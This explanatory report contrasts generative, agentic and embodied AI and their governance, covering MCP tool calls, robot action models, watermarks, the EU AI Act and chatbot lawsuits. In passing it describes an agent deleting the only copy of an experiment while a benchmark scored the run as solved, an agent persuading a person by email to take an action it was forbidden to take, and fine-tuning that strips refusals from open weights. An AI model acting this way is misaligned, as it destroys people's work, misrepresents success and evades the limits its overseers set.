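# From generative to agentic to embodied AI: why systems that act pose different governance problems from systems that produce content

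## What are generative, agentic and embodied AI?

A generative artificial intelligence (AI) system produces content such as text, images, sound, video or code. With limited human direction, an AI agent pursues a goal over several steps and can act through other software. Embodied AI senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, a vehicle or a drone. Generative AI became a mass product after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Developers have since connected the same kind of model to mailboxes, databases, payment systems and robots. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether systems that act need their own rules, or whether the law on products, contracts, machinery and negligence already covers them.

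Generative, agentic and embodied AI differ in what lies between the model's output and its effect in the world. With generative AI, a reader, viewer or listener has to do something with the output before anything else changes. An agent's output goes to a tool, which is a function the agent can call to read from or change something outside the model, such as a database or a bank account. In embodied AI, the output drives a motor. To see the difference, suppose a care home resident, Mrs Novak, has to take a blood-pressure tablet at 8 a.m. every day, and the home wants AI to help.

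### A reader: the model answers a prompt

A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text. The model takes in a prompt and produces its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text so far and runs the model again on the longer text, until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply. The process then stops without having changed anything outside the conversation. Image generators work differently internally, but their output is also just content, a file that somebody may or may not use.

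A nurse asks the chatbot to draft a staff-room reminder about Mrs Novak's 8 a.m. dose, and the chatbot writes 8 p.m. instead. If the nurse knows the schedule, she corrects the draft. Otherwise, a colleague follows the note and Mrs Novak misses her morning dose. The mistake can therefore do harm, but only if both the nurse and her colleague fail to notice it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call this a mediated environment, in which the system influences the world only through people who interpret its output, decide and act.

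The reader who catches the model's mistakes also has to take every action. When a model has no tools, "you become its hands", as Rafael Granados wrote in *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, a note from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards. The person opens the calendar, finds the document and sends the email, while the model guesses at information it lacks. The chatbot in the care home, for example, cannot check whether any of Mrs Novak's tablets are left in the cupboard.

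The reader can also be software, which makes it harder to separate producing content from acting. If the home's messaging system sends every draft straight to staff phones, the model is the same as before, but nobody checks the text before it goes out. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats content and action as a continuum because model outputs increasingly serve as intermediate steps in planning, tool use and execution.

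### A tool: the agent works in a loop

Inside an agent, the language model still only produces tokens. Software around the model checks the output for tool calls, which follow a fixed format, and carries them out. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from December 2024, describes agents as "typically just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". A person sets a goal. The model receives the goal with a list of available tools, works out a next step and produces a tool call. The software runs the call and adds the result to the model's input, so the next step depends on what happened. The cycle repeats until the task is complete or the agent reaches a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds. The agent may also pause for a person's decision.

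Anthropic separates agents in this sense from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps in code and the model only fills them in. A care home could run a workflow that counts the tablets every evening and drafts an order when fewer than seven remain. An agent would get the instruction "make sure Mrs Novak has her tablets" and choose the steps itself, so nobody would have reviewed them beforehand. People also use the word "agent" more loosely. The programmer Simon Willison complained in *Building effective agents*, a blog post on Anthropic's guide, that most people who talk about agents seem to assume everyone shares their definition. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set out seven definitions from computer science alone.

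The common way to connect tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A pharmacy that wants agents to place orders runs an MCP server, a small program that offers the pharmacy's functions in a standard format. The specification of the Model Context Protocol lays down how the exchange goes:

1. The AI application asks the server what tools it has. The server returns a list, in which each tool has a name, usually a plain-language description, and a schema that fixes what a call must contain.
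2. The model, with that list in its input, produces a call: the tool's name plus values for its parameters, say a drug, a strength and a quantity.
3. The server carries out the call and returns the result, or an error message that the model can use to correct the call and try again.

The specification also recommends a human in the loop, meaning a person who can deny a call. Because it uses "should", which marks a recommendation in technical standards, rather than "must", which marks a requirement, an application with no approval step can still comply. One request from a user often sets off several calls. In an example from the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), preparing for a meeting might involve separate calls to the calendar, messages, email and stored documents. By August 2026, MCP calls from ChatGPT users had reached 98 times their January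 level.

The care home could also use an agent with three tools, for reading the medication record, placing pharmacy orders and editing the medication schedule. The agent reads the record, finds three tablets left, orders a new box and updates the schedule to match the delivery. If the record lists both 5 mg and an older prescription for 10 mg, the agent might order the 10 mg tablets and enter them in the schedule. This error takes effect without anyone having to believe or act on a text. The pharmacy packs the box, the morning shift sees what looks like the home's own record, and the agent relies on the wrong entry on its next round. Anthropic's guide warns of such compounding errors. People can still cancel the order and restore the entry if someone notices in time, and a nurse still hands Mrs Novak the tablet.

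### A motor: the robot turns images into movement

Most robots still run pre-programmed routines or have a person steering them remotely, as Parada (2026) notes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Google DeepMind's announcement of its latest robot models. The newer approach uses a vision-language-action model (VLA), which converts camera images and a plain-language instruction into motor commands.

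At each moment the VLA receives images, the current positions of the robot's joints and the instruction. By default, the model in *CogACT2* (2026) takes four images: the current view from a main camera, the view from a camera on each wrist, and the main camera's view from one second earlier. The VLA outputs a short sequence of future movements, which engineers call an action chunk and write as $A = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \ldots, a_{t+H-1}]$, where $H$ is the number of steps. For the surgical robot in *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026), each $a$ holds target positions for the arms and the instruments.

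VLAs produce these numbers in one of two ways, according to *ActionCache* (2026). Some cut movement into tokens and predict them one after another, much as a chatbot predicts words. Many recent ones generate the whole chunk at once, often with a method called flow matching. In training, developers take a recorded demonstration $A$ and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$A^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau A$$

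At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the demonstration. The network learns to predict $A - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. In use there is no demonstration, so the network starts from fresh noise and follows the direction it predicts until it reaches a movement that suits the images and the instruction. The 552-billion-parameter model in *ScaleVLA* (2026) does this in four steps.

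The starting noise determines the chunk when everything else stays fixed, so a robot that faces the same scene twice with new noise may move differently the second time. The robot also carries out part of a movement on old information. On one set of test tasks, *ScaleVLA* predicts 16 steps and executes eight of them before it computes a new chunk. If Mrs Novak pulls back her hand during those eight steps, the arm keeps following commands based on images of where her hand used to be, unless a separate safety system stops it.

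A VLA handles a single movement, such as a grasp. For a whole errand, developers add a planning model, which brings the agent's loop into embodied AI. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe a "physical agent" for which developers declare VLAs and navigation functions as tools. The planning model calls "go to the shelf" or "pick up the box" as a software agent calls a pharmacy's ordering function, then checks the video to see whether the step worked. In their demonstration, a four-legged robot fetches a snack on request. The checking is still rough. The model assigned video frames to the correct one of five stages of progress 57.4% of the time, and its estimates of when a key event occurred, such as the moment to stop pouring, were off by 0.96 seconds on average.

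In the care home, the robot drives to the cupboard, takes a tablet from Mrs Novak's box, goes to her room and hands it to her. Unlike the other two versions, this one has no nurse at the last step. If the gripper opens a second early, the tablet lands on the floor and the errand takes a minute longer. But if the robot reaches into the neighbouring box or goes to the wrong room, a resident may swallow the wrong medicine within seconds, and correcting a record will not undo that.

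That last point depends partly on how the example is set up. A care home could have a nurse check what the robot brings, and a hospital could let a software agent set the rate of an infusion pump with no robot or person in between. An agent's tools can also control motors. In his survey of MCP tools, Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute counts both steering a drone and sending an email as agent actions. Generative AI usually affects the world through a reader, agentic AI through a tool, and embodied AI through a motor, but a single product may combine these routes.

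### Autonomy, action space and other scales

The three kinds are easy to mistake for rungs on a ladder, with each more independent and more capable than the last. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's paper is useful against this because it breaks agency into four properties and grades each from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction, and its grades adapt the car industry's levels of driving automation. Efficacy is the power to change an environment, weighted by how much that environment matters. Goal complexity runs from one simple aim pursued directly to many subgoals that the system has to balance and put in order. Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can do. They score four systems, which include AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and the driverless cars of the company Waymo:

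| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The scores are judgements, and the two language models are long out of date, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers. AlphaGo has more autonomy than the chatbot but almost no power over anything beyond a Go board. The car has the most autonomy of the four but a narrower range than the chatbot. A factory arm that repeats one programmed weld would score near the bottom for autonomy, goal complexity and generality on the same definitions. It would still get a 3 for efficacy, the same as Claude with its tools, because even a tightly constrained machine in a physical space starts at 3. A robot can therefore have far less autonomy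 than a program on a server.

The efficacy scale has a gap, though. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recognise three environments: simulated, mediated (through people) and physical (through contact with tangible objects). An agent that moves money between bank accounts fits none of them, because the money is real, no person has to carry out the transfer, and nothing tangible moves. They place Claude "primarily" in the mediated environment but add that it can shape the world more directly through calls to other software, which in effect concedes the gap. Governance questions require a separate category for agents that act on the world directly through software.

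Action space, the set of actions a system can take, helps to fill the gap, though it is not one of the four scales. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, discusses it alongside autonomy and goal complexity and explains what determines each. An agent's tools determine its action space. Its autonomy depends on how it is configured. Voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri ask the user for input at most steps, while the coding agent Claude Code can complete many steps from one prompt and has a mode that skips requests for permission. Goal complexity depends on the underlying model and on how much the system can hold in memory. Different people can therefore adjust different properties. The care home, as the deployer (whoever puts a system to use), could reduce the agent's action space by removing the ordering tool while still letting it read the record, or lower its autonomy by keeping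 the tool but requiring a nurse to approve every order. Neither option requires changing the model. These choices matter more as agents gain tools that change things, which by February 2026 made up 65% of the tool use Stein estimated.

### Where the three-stage story comes from

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, did much to popularise the idea that AI advances from generating to acting to moving about, through his keynote at the CES technology fair in Las Vegas in January 2025. As Kinney (2025) reports in *NVIDIA charts a course from agentic AI to physical AI*, Huang described four stages, starting with perception AI, which recognises images and sounds, followed by generative AI, agentic AI and, as "the next phase", physical AI. NVIDIA's *CES 2025 Highlights* summarised the sequence in a paragraph that runs from image recognition through ChatGPT to agents and ends "Next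 up: physical AI". The press repeated the idea, and Fortune (2025) ran part of its coverage under a heading about what comes after generative AI. The step from generating to acting was already being discussed in 2024, when the consultancy McKinsey called agents the next frontier of generative AI.

The stages were loosely defined even at their source. In Kinney's account, Huang described agentic AI as AI that can "perceive, reason, plan and act". In NVIDIA's own recap of the speech, nearly the same words describe physical AI, and the quotation moves straight from generative to physical AI with no agentic stage between them. NVIDIA also benefits from a story in which the next stage is always about to begin, since it sells computers for training models and for simulating and running robots. Huang valued agents and robots together as a multi-trillion-dollar opportunity.

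The sequence is still roughly right as a history of one family of general-purpose models. Huang asked his audience to picture a language model whose prompt tells a robot to pick up a box and whose output tokens are actions. Some VLAs work this way, and most build on a model that first learned from images and text.

The sequence from generative to agentic to embodied AI is wrong as a history of the field. Industrial robots worked in car factories in the 1960s. Software was placing stock-market orders without human approval in the 2000s, and Waymo was carrying passengers in driverless cars in Phoenix in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote, already defines an agent as something that perceives through sensors and acts through effectors. By that definition, systems that act are older and more ordinary than programs that only write.

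In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue for new policy, but they call embodied AI an evolution of traditional robotics and the term partly a marketing technique to set recent products apart. They place it where classical robots and agentic AI overlap, which excludes a factory arm that only repeats the same weld. This report uses a broader definition that includes older machines that sense their surroundings and steer by them, whether or not they use a language model. Many such machines came under safety rules long before anyone described AI as moving from generative to agentic to embodied. Perlo and colleagues think those rules, written for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles, are insufficient for highly autonomous machines that keep learning after their makers have tested them.

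## How are content generators governed?

A content generator changes nothing until someone uses its output, so most of the rules governing it apply when the content leaves the system or when it reaches people. Providers filter what their models produce and mark it as artificial, platforms take items down, and courts can award damages to people the content has harmed. How well each measure works depends on how the harm occurs.

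### How content does harm

Deception and impersonation work only if the victim believes the content is real, and people are poor judges of that. In a 2025 Microsoft study that Zhang and colleagues cite, participants correctly identified AI-generated images only 62% of the time. Three seconds of recorded speech are enough to clone a voice. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to fraudsters who had faked his colleagues on a video call. False statements and harmful advice also cause harm when people believe them. American doctors reported in 2025 on a 60-year-old man who had poisoned himself by replacing his table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT.

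A sexual deepfake can humiliate the woman it depicts even if every viewer knows it is fake. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 46 women, roughly one in six of the female members, and four men to deepfake pornography. This count is broad, since only eight of the 50, all women, had manipulated sexual images of them online at the time. Another 22 appeared on pages that put their biography or portrait next to a link to a "nudifier", an app that turns photographs of people into fake nudes, and some were linked only by leftover search results.

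Copyright fits the pattern least well. A model can reproduce a protected work in its output, but much of the dispute is about copying that developers did before anyone used their models. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Labeling a chatbot's answers would not have helped the affected authors.

### Filters, removal and lawsuits

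Providers train their models to refuse certain requests, and many also run separate classifiers that check the user's prompt and the model's output. These filters work best when the provider runs the model on its own servers. If the provider publishes the weights (the numbers a model has learned), anyone can download them. As Zhang and colleagues explain, fairly light retraining then weakens or removes the refusals. The provider's terms of use and logs don't cover the downloaded copy.

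Once content is online, removal depends on platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to process notices of illegal content, and it requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the wider risks of what they spread. Shultz and colleagues argue that the Act fails the women in their study because it applies only after the harm, leaves victims to find and report the images themselves, and places its strictest duties on large platforms, while most of the material is on small sites, often outside the EU. The United States and the United Kingdom now require removal within 48 hours, but the EU has no fixed deadline.

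Lawsuits come last, and the outcome often depends on what a reader believed. An Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that he could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal saw no reason for him to doubt the chatbot and awarded him C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. Warnings about errors can protect the company as well as the reader. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The journalist had seen OpenAI's warnings, checked the claim and never published it. A Georgia court rejected Walters's defamation claim, in part because the journalist hadn't believed the statement and a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have either.

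### How a machine-readable mark works

AI-generated content can be identified by a visible label that people can read or a machine-readable mark that software can detect. A platform can use the mark to add a label, and a journalist can use it to check a picture. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is a voluntary guide for companies that have to mark or label content. Under the code, providers should add signed metadata and a hidden watermark, and can also use fingerprinting or logging.

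Signed metadata is a record attached to the file. The provider's software computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if the file changes, and records that AI made the content and when. It then signs the record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who issued the record and whether the file has changed since. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, C2PA, an open industry standard for recording where content came from, is the only technology that meets the code's criteria.

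The record can be lost because it is stored as metadata, separate from the picture itself. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and some platforms discard it when they re-encode uploads. Most genuine photographs have no such record, so its absence doesn't prove that a picture is fake.

A watermark sits in the content itself. In an image, it is a pattern of pixel changes too faint to see. For text, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described a well-known method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks each token, the software uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" part and the rest. It then raises the scores of the green tokens slightly, so the model picks them more often. A detector that knows the rule for dividing the vocabulary counts the green tokens. If $\gamma$ is the green share of the vocabulary and $g$ is the number of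 green tokens among $T$, the detector computes

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, a person who writes 200 tokens will use about 100 green ones. A text with 140 green tokens gives $z = 5.7$, which would happen by chance in roughly one in 100 million texts.

The watermark is harder to detect in short messages. A 20-token message with the same 70% share of green tokens has a $z$ of only 1.8, too low to accuse anyone. Rewriting also weakens the signal, because whether a token is green depends on the token before it. If someone replaces half the tokens at random, about a quarter of the pairs survive, the number of green tokens falls from 140 to about 110, and $z$ drops to 1.4. Someone who runs an open-weight model themselves can leave out the watermarking step, unless the developer has trained the mark into the weights.

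Fingerprinting avoids some of these problems. The provider stores a compact description of each output and compares suspect files with it, so no mark has to survive in the file. But someone has to run the database and decide who may search it. Signed metadata also raises privacy problems. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video evidence, objected to a draft of the code because the draft gave no explicit guidance on what counts as personal data in signed metadata.

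A watermark is also useless without a detector that recognises its particular pattern. According to Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Google has been working with Apple, ElevenLabs, NVIDIA, OpenAI and others on its SynthID watermark. Zhang and colleagues conclude that checking watermarks still requires more coordination between institutions than exists.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

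The EU has turned labels and marks into legal duties. Article 50 of its AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain how the Commission reads it. The guidelines are not binding. Article 50 contains four duties, all with exceptions for some lawful uses against crime:

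| Duty | Who has to do it | Other main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with an AI system | Provider | The AI is obvious |
| Mark artificial audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them | Provider | Standard editing and minor changes |
| Tell people that a system is inferring their emotions or categorising them from biometric data | Deployer | None |
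| Label deepfakes, and AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Text that a person has reviewed and a publisher takes editorial responsibility for |

The Commission limits the exception for obvious AI to cases where an average person would have almost no doubt that AI is involved. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) quotes the Act's definition of a deepfake, which has to resemble existing people, objects, places or events and falsely appear authentic. The deployer's intention is irrelevant, and it is enough that the person or thing could plausibly have existed. Artistic and satirical works get lighter labelling.

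Article 50 requires marking techniques to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible. The guidelines allow a provider to use a single technique that meets all four requirements, but the law firm Paul Weiss points out that the Commission has not identified one, so in practice providers have to combine several. Metadata alone is enough only in narrow cases, such as a car's navigation system whose output cannot leave the vehicle.

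The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gave providers until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output of generative systems, including general-purpose ones, that were on the market before 2 August. Newer systems had to mark their output from the start. The extension covered only marking, so a chatbot from 2025 still had to tell users from 2 August that it was an AI. Deployers had no extra time to label deepfakes, but they don't have to label those they made before August. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms.

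A company can use the code of practice to show that it complies. As of 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, 103 of which had signed the part on marking. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among them. Elon Musk's xAI was not on the list. Its chatbot, Grok, had been at the centre of a scandal over sexual deepfakes in early 2026. Creatives Unite's *Roadmap to August* recounts that French authorities opened an investigation into images in which Grok had undressed women and teenagers. The code would have done little for those victims, because it covers only lawful deepfakes. The guidelines add that labelling an image does not affect whether it is illegal.

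### The ban on nudifiers

For sexual deepfakes, the EU therefore went further and banned the systems that make them. Since 2 December 2026, the amended AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to a provider if the system's purpose is to produce such material. It also applies if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can obtain without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards against it.

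The second case matters more for ordinary image generators because it makes filters a legal duty. The regulation's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on reports. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report to them.

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the ban on use probably doesn't cover a teenager who uses AI at home to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image. His conduct is a matter for criminal law, while the AI Act is meant to keep him from finding a tool that will make the image.

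On the first day of the EU's ban on AI nudifiers, most of the biggest nudifier sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) put the number at nine of the top ten, which together had over 38 million visits worldwide in October, more than six million of them from the EU. The one site that had apparently gone offline was under Estonian law. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover, and the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading. One day is too short to judge the ban, but operators outside the EU may well ignore it as long as app stores, search engines and payment companies continue to serve them.

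### The person in the middle

Apart from the nudifier ban and some of the copyright disputes, these instruments assume that harm occurs through a person who reads, believes, shares or uses the content, so warning that person or removing the content in time can prevent it. The guidelines explicitly justify warnings on the grounds that telling people content comes from AI will help them make informed decisions. The exception for reviewed text rests on the same assumption but relies on an editor instead of a label.

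The assumption also determines what the rules leave out. An AI agent must identify itself when it deals with people, and content it makes for them must be marked. But the guidelines exempt actions that no person is meant to perceive directly, such as a web request, and messages that only machines process. If the care home's agent orders the wrong tablets directly through the pharmacy's software, Article 50 doesn't require a mark on the order, and a mark wouldn't correct the mistake.

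Companion chatbots test the assumption even though they only produce content. Character.AI let users talk with invented characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, talked with one of them for months and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She alleged that the chatbot had drawn him into an emotional and sexualised relationship, and that the company had failed to protect him when he wrote about suicide. Other families also sued, including the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado.

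Sewell knew he was talking to a machine, according to Kevin Roose's *New York Times* report, *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?* (2024). A notice above every chat reminded users that "everything Characters say is made up!" Despite this accurate label, he became attached to the character. Content removal did not protect him either, because the conversation was private, so nobody else could report it, and much of the alleged harm came from months of messages that a filter might not have flagged individually.

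These are allegations, and no court has ruled on what caused the deaths. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of Garcia's case proceed. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and allowed product liability claims over defects in the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Character.AI and Google, which the families had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, before the case reached a jury.

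Even a warning about the danger itself may not be enough. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. In its defence, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. If so, the system repeatedly gave the correct advice but continued the conversation.

Lawmakers still rely partly on reminders. The guidelines recommend repeating the notice that users are talking to an AI where they may form emotional attachments, and they apply the duty to give notice to robotic companion pets too. A Californian law in force since January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are not talking to a human. Reminders may help users who have forgotten they are talking to an AI, but they do little for those who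 know and are attached anyway. The Californian law also requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which comes closer to the problem the families described. Character.AI went furthest when it stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats in November 2025.

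## What changes when an output becomes an action?

Labels, filters and takedown rules rely on a person coming between an output and its effect. When an agent acts through a tool, there may be no such person, and several researchers have argued that governance must change in such cases.

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) made an early version of the case. It treats agency as a matter of degree and names four properties that increase it: the system gets a goal without instructions on how to reach it, affects the world without a person in between, behaves as if it were pursuing a measurable objective, and makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) draws a sharper contrast with chatbots. A chatbot can explain how to run a phishing campaign, which tricks people into handing over their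 passwords, but an agent can run the campaign. Kolt therefore describes agents as "not mere tools, but actors". In computer security, Zhang and colleagues similarly found that defences built for systems that only take in and give out text do not fully carry over to models that can call tools.

The argument that runs through this work has five premises and a conclusion:

1. An action can take effect before anyone reviews it.
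2. Some actions are irreversible.
3. Errors compound over many steps.
4. The risk depends on an agent's tools, permissions and surroundings, which the model's developer may not know.
5. An agent uses someone's authority, and can bind that person or harm others.
6. Controls on outputs are therefore not enough.

### Acting before anyone looks

The chatbot's wrong reminder about Mrs Novak's tablet has no effect until a nurse uses it, but the care home's agent places its order as soon as the software runs the call. A nurse who opens the log an hour later learns of the order too late to decide whether it should be placed. Zhang and colleagues list opening files, retrieving passwords, running code and moving money among the actions that may be over before a human reviewer steps in.

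When a model calls a tool, it still produces only text, but the effect of that text depends on what receives it. Writing "order 28 tablets, 10 mg" in a chat window does not place an order, but the same request formatted as a tool call goes to software that executes valid calls. A company can connect a model to such software without changing the model, so a regulator who examines only the model will miss the change.

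A more serious objection is that automated systems have acted without anyone's approval for decades. Examples include thermostats, lifts, anti-lock brakes and the trading software that has at times helped to crash markets within minutes. Kolt quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who was already warning in 1960 about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people cannot intervene before it is complete.

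People review what most of these machines will do in advance, though. The engineer who designs a lift controller can list the commands it will issue and test them. Chan and colleagues point out that many factory robots are highly autonomous but stay inside the factory and affect only what they are making. The care home's agent chooses its own steps, so nobody reviews the order in advance or at the time. This distinction holds better for thermostats than for the software that already makes decisions in courts, hospitals and public services. Chan and colleagues see their work as continuing research on such automated decisions, and expect many of the same harms.

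This premise is hardest to defend when the reader doesn't check the output. Chan and colleagues cite 2016 research which found that people in an emergency will follow a robot into further danger because they assume its designers were competent. A nurse who forwards every draft unread protects Mrs Novak no better than an automatic sender would, so moving from a chatbot to an agent changes little in her care home. But people can learn to check. The home can train its staff or require a second signature, and the journalist in *Walters* did check what ChatGPT had told him. The objection also weakens the usual remedy for agents, which is human approval, since people who approve AI-written text without checking it will probably approve an agent's requests the same way.

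### What nobody can undo

An undo button works as long as an action's effects stay inside the software. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains why undoing fails for agents. Developers can save an agent's state at intervals and later return it to an earlier checkpoint. This restores the agent's memory and plan, but it doesn't reverse a payment the agent has already sent. The agent may then send the payment again, because its restored memory dates from before the first one. Payment systems normally catch duplicates by giving each request a key and rejecting a second request with the same key. But an agent's model writes the request anew each time, so the keys may not match.

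*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project and cleared the largest directory it could find. That directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The deletion destroyed weeks of computation, but the benchmark scored the run as solved.

The same command would have done little damage if there had been a backup. Whether an action can be undone therefore depends on its circumstances and timing as well as on the action itself. The care home can perhaps cancel a pharmacy order for free until the courier leaves, but it can't undo the order once Mrs Novak has swallowed the tablet.

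Content can be just as permanent as an action, which complicates the distinction between the two. A woman who gets a sexual deepfake removed from one site may find it on another, and Zhang and colleagues add that generators can cheaply produce new versions after each removal. Much of what agents do, by contrast, is easy to reverse. For example, programmers usually keep earlier versions of their code, so they can undo an agent's edits. But even if irreversible actions are rare, an agent can take one during a routine task such as freeing disk space.

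### Speech as action

The deepfake raises a wider doubt about the contrast between content and action. In lectures in the 1950s, the philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people act by speaking when they promise, give orders, name ships or marry. People can also commit fraud and incitement with words alone, and the fraudsters who targeted Arup needed only a fake video call. Computer code is text that becomes a process when someone runs it. If speech is already action, then generative AI already acts, and agents may not need new forms of governance.

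Most of these examples still involve a second person. An Arup employee made the transfers, a crowd has to follow the inciter, and someone has to run the malicious code. That second person has a chance to stop the harm, and the law can warn, train or punish them. When an agent makes the transfer itself, that chance is gone. The difference therefore depends on whether a person has to act on the output or a machine executes it, even if the output is only words. Code, for example, becomes an action when a coding agent runs what it has just written.

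Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley draw a similar distinction in their 2023 article on liability for harmful AI speech, which Kolt cites. They leave out agents that produce malware or cause physical injury, on the grounds that these cases concern conduct.

The reply doesn't cover sexual deepfakes, where Zhang and colleagues regard the fabricated image itself as the harm. It also doesn't address agents that use speech to get around limits on their actions. Kolt mentions a scenario from OpenAI researchers in which an agent is allowed to send emails but not to take some other action, so it emails a person and persuades them to take it. Removing the tool for the forbidden action doesn't help in that case, because the action again depends on a human recipient, and the old questions about deception and warnings apply again.

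### The arithmetic of many steps

Suppose that an agent makes an error at each step with probability $p$, and that errors are independent, so a mistake at one step makes a mistake at the next neither more nor less likely. The agent completes $n$ steps without an error with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one error is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right ($p = 0.01$) has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in $n = 100$ steps ($P = 1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$), and the chance passes one half at step 69. A chatbot that answers a single question runs the 1% risk once, and a reader sees the answer before any further step depends on it.

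This calculation assumes that nobody corrects errors along the way. If a check after each step catches and fixes a share $c$ of the errors, a step leaves an error behind with probability $p(1-c)$. A check that catches half of them lowers the 63% to 39%, and one that catches nine in ten lowers it to just under 10%. Better models also lower the error rate. An agent has an even chance of completing roughly $0.69/p$ steps without error, so halving the error rate doubles that number. Rahman and colleagues note that the length of the tasks coding agents complete unsupervised is doubling about twice a year, which would be impossible if the error rate were fixed and no errors were corrected.

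In practice, errors are not independent. Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In the first two fields, where they had a label for every step, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the one before it was wrong. This clustering hardly changes the chance that a run contains an error. If errors still made up 1% of all steps but were 12 times as likely after another error, a run of 100 steps would contain at least one about 60% of the time, compared with 63% if errors were independent. But *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how one mistake can lead to others. A wrong ID or a missing filter stays in the agent's working material, later steps reuse it as if it were correct, and the result is internally consistent but wrong.

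After a first mistake, the agents in Rahman and colleagues' sample solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the error. Recovery depended on the task and on feedback. Software-engineering agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered anyway, because the environment exposed what they had overlooked. Agents that operated a computer noticed more of their errors but stayed stuck. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test set in a survival game, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors but lost track of details when no error signal prompted them. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long tasks, also reports that models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without an outside check. This is a problem for the care home, because the pharmacy's software confirms an order for the wrong tablets instead of returning an error message.

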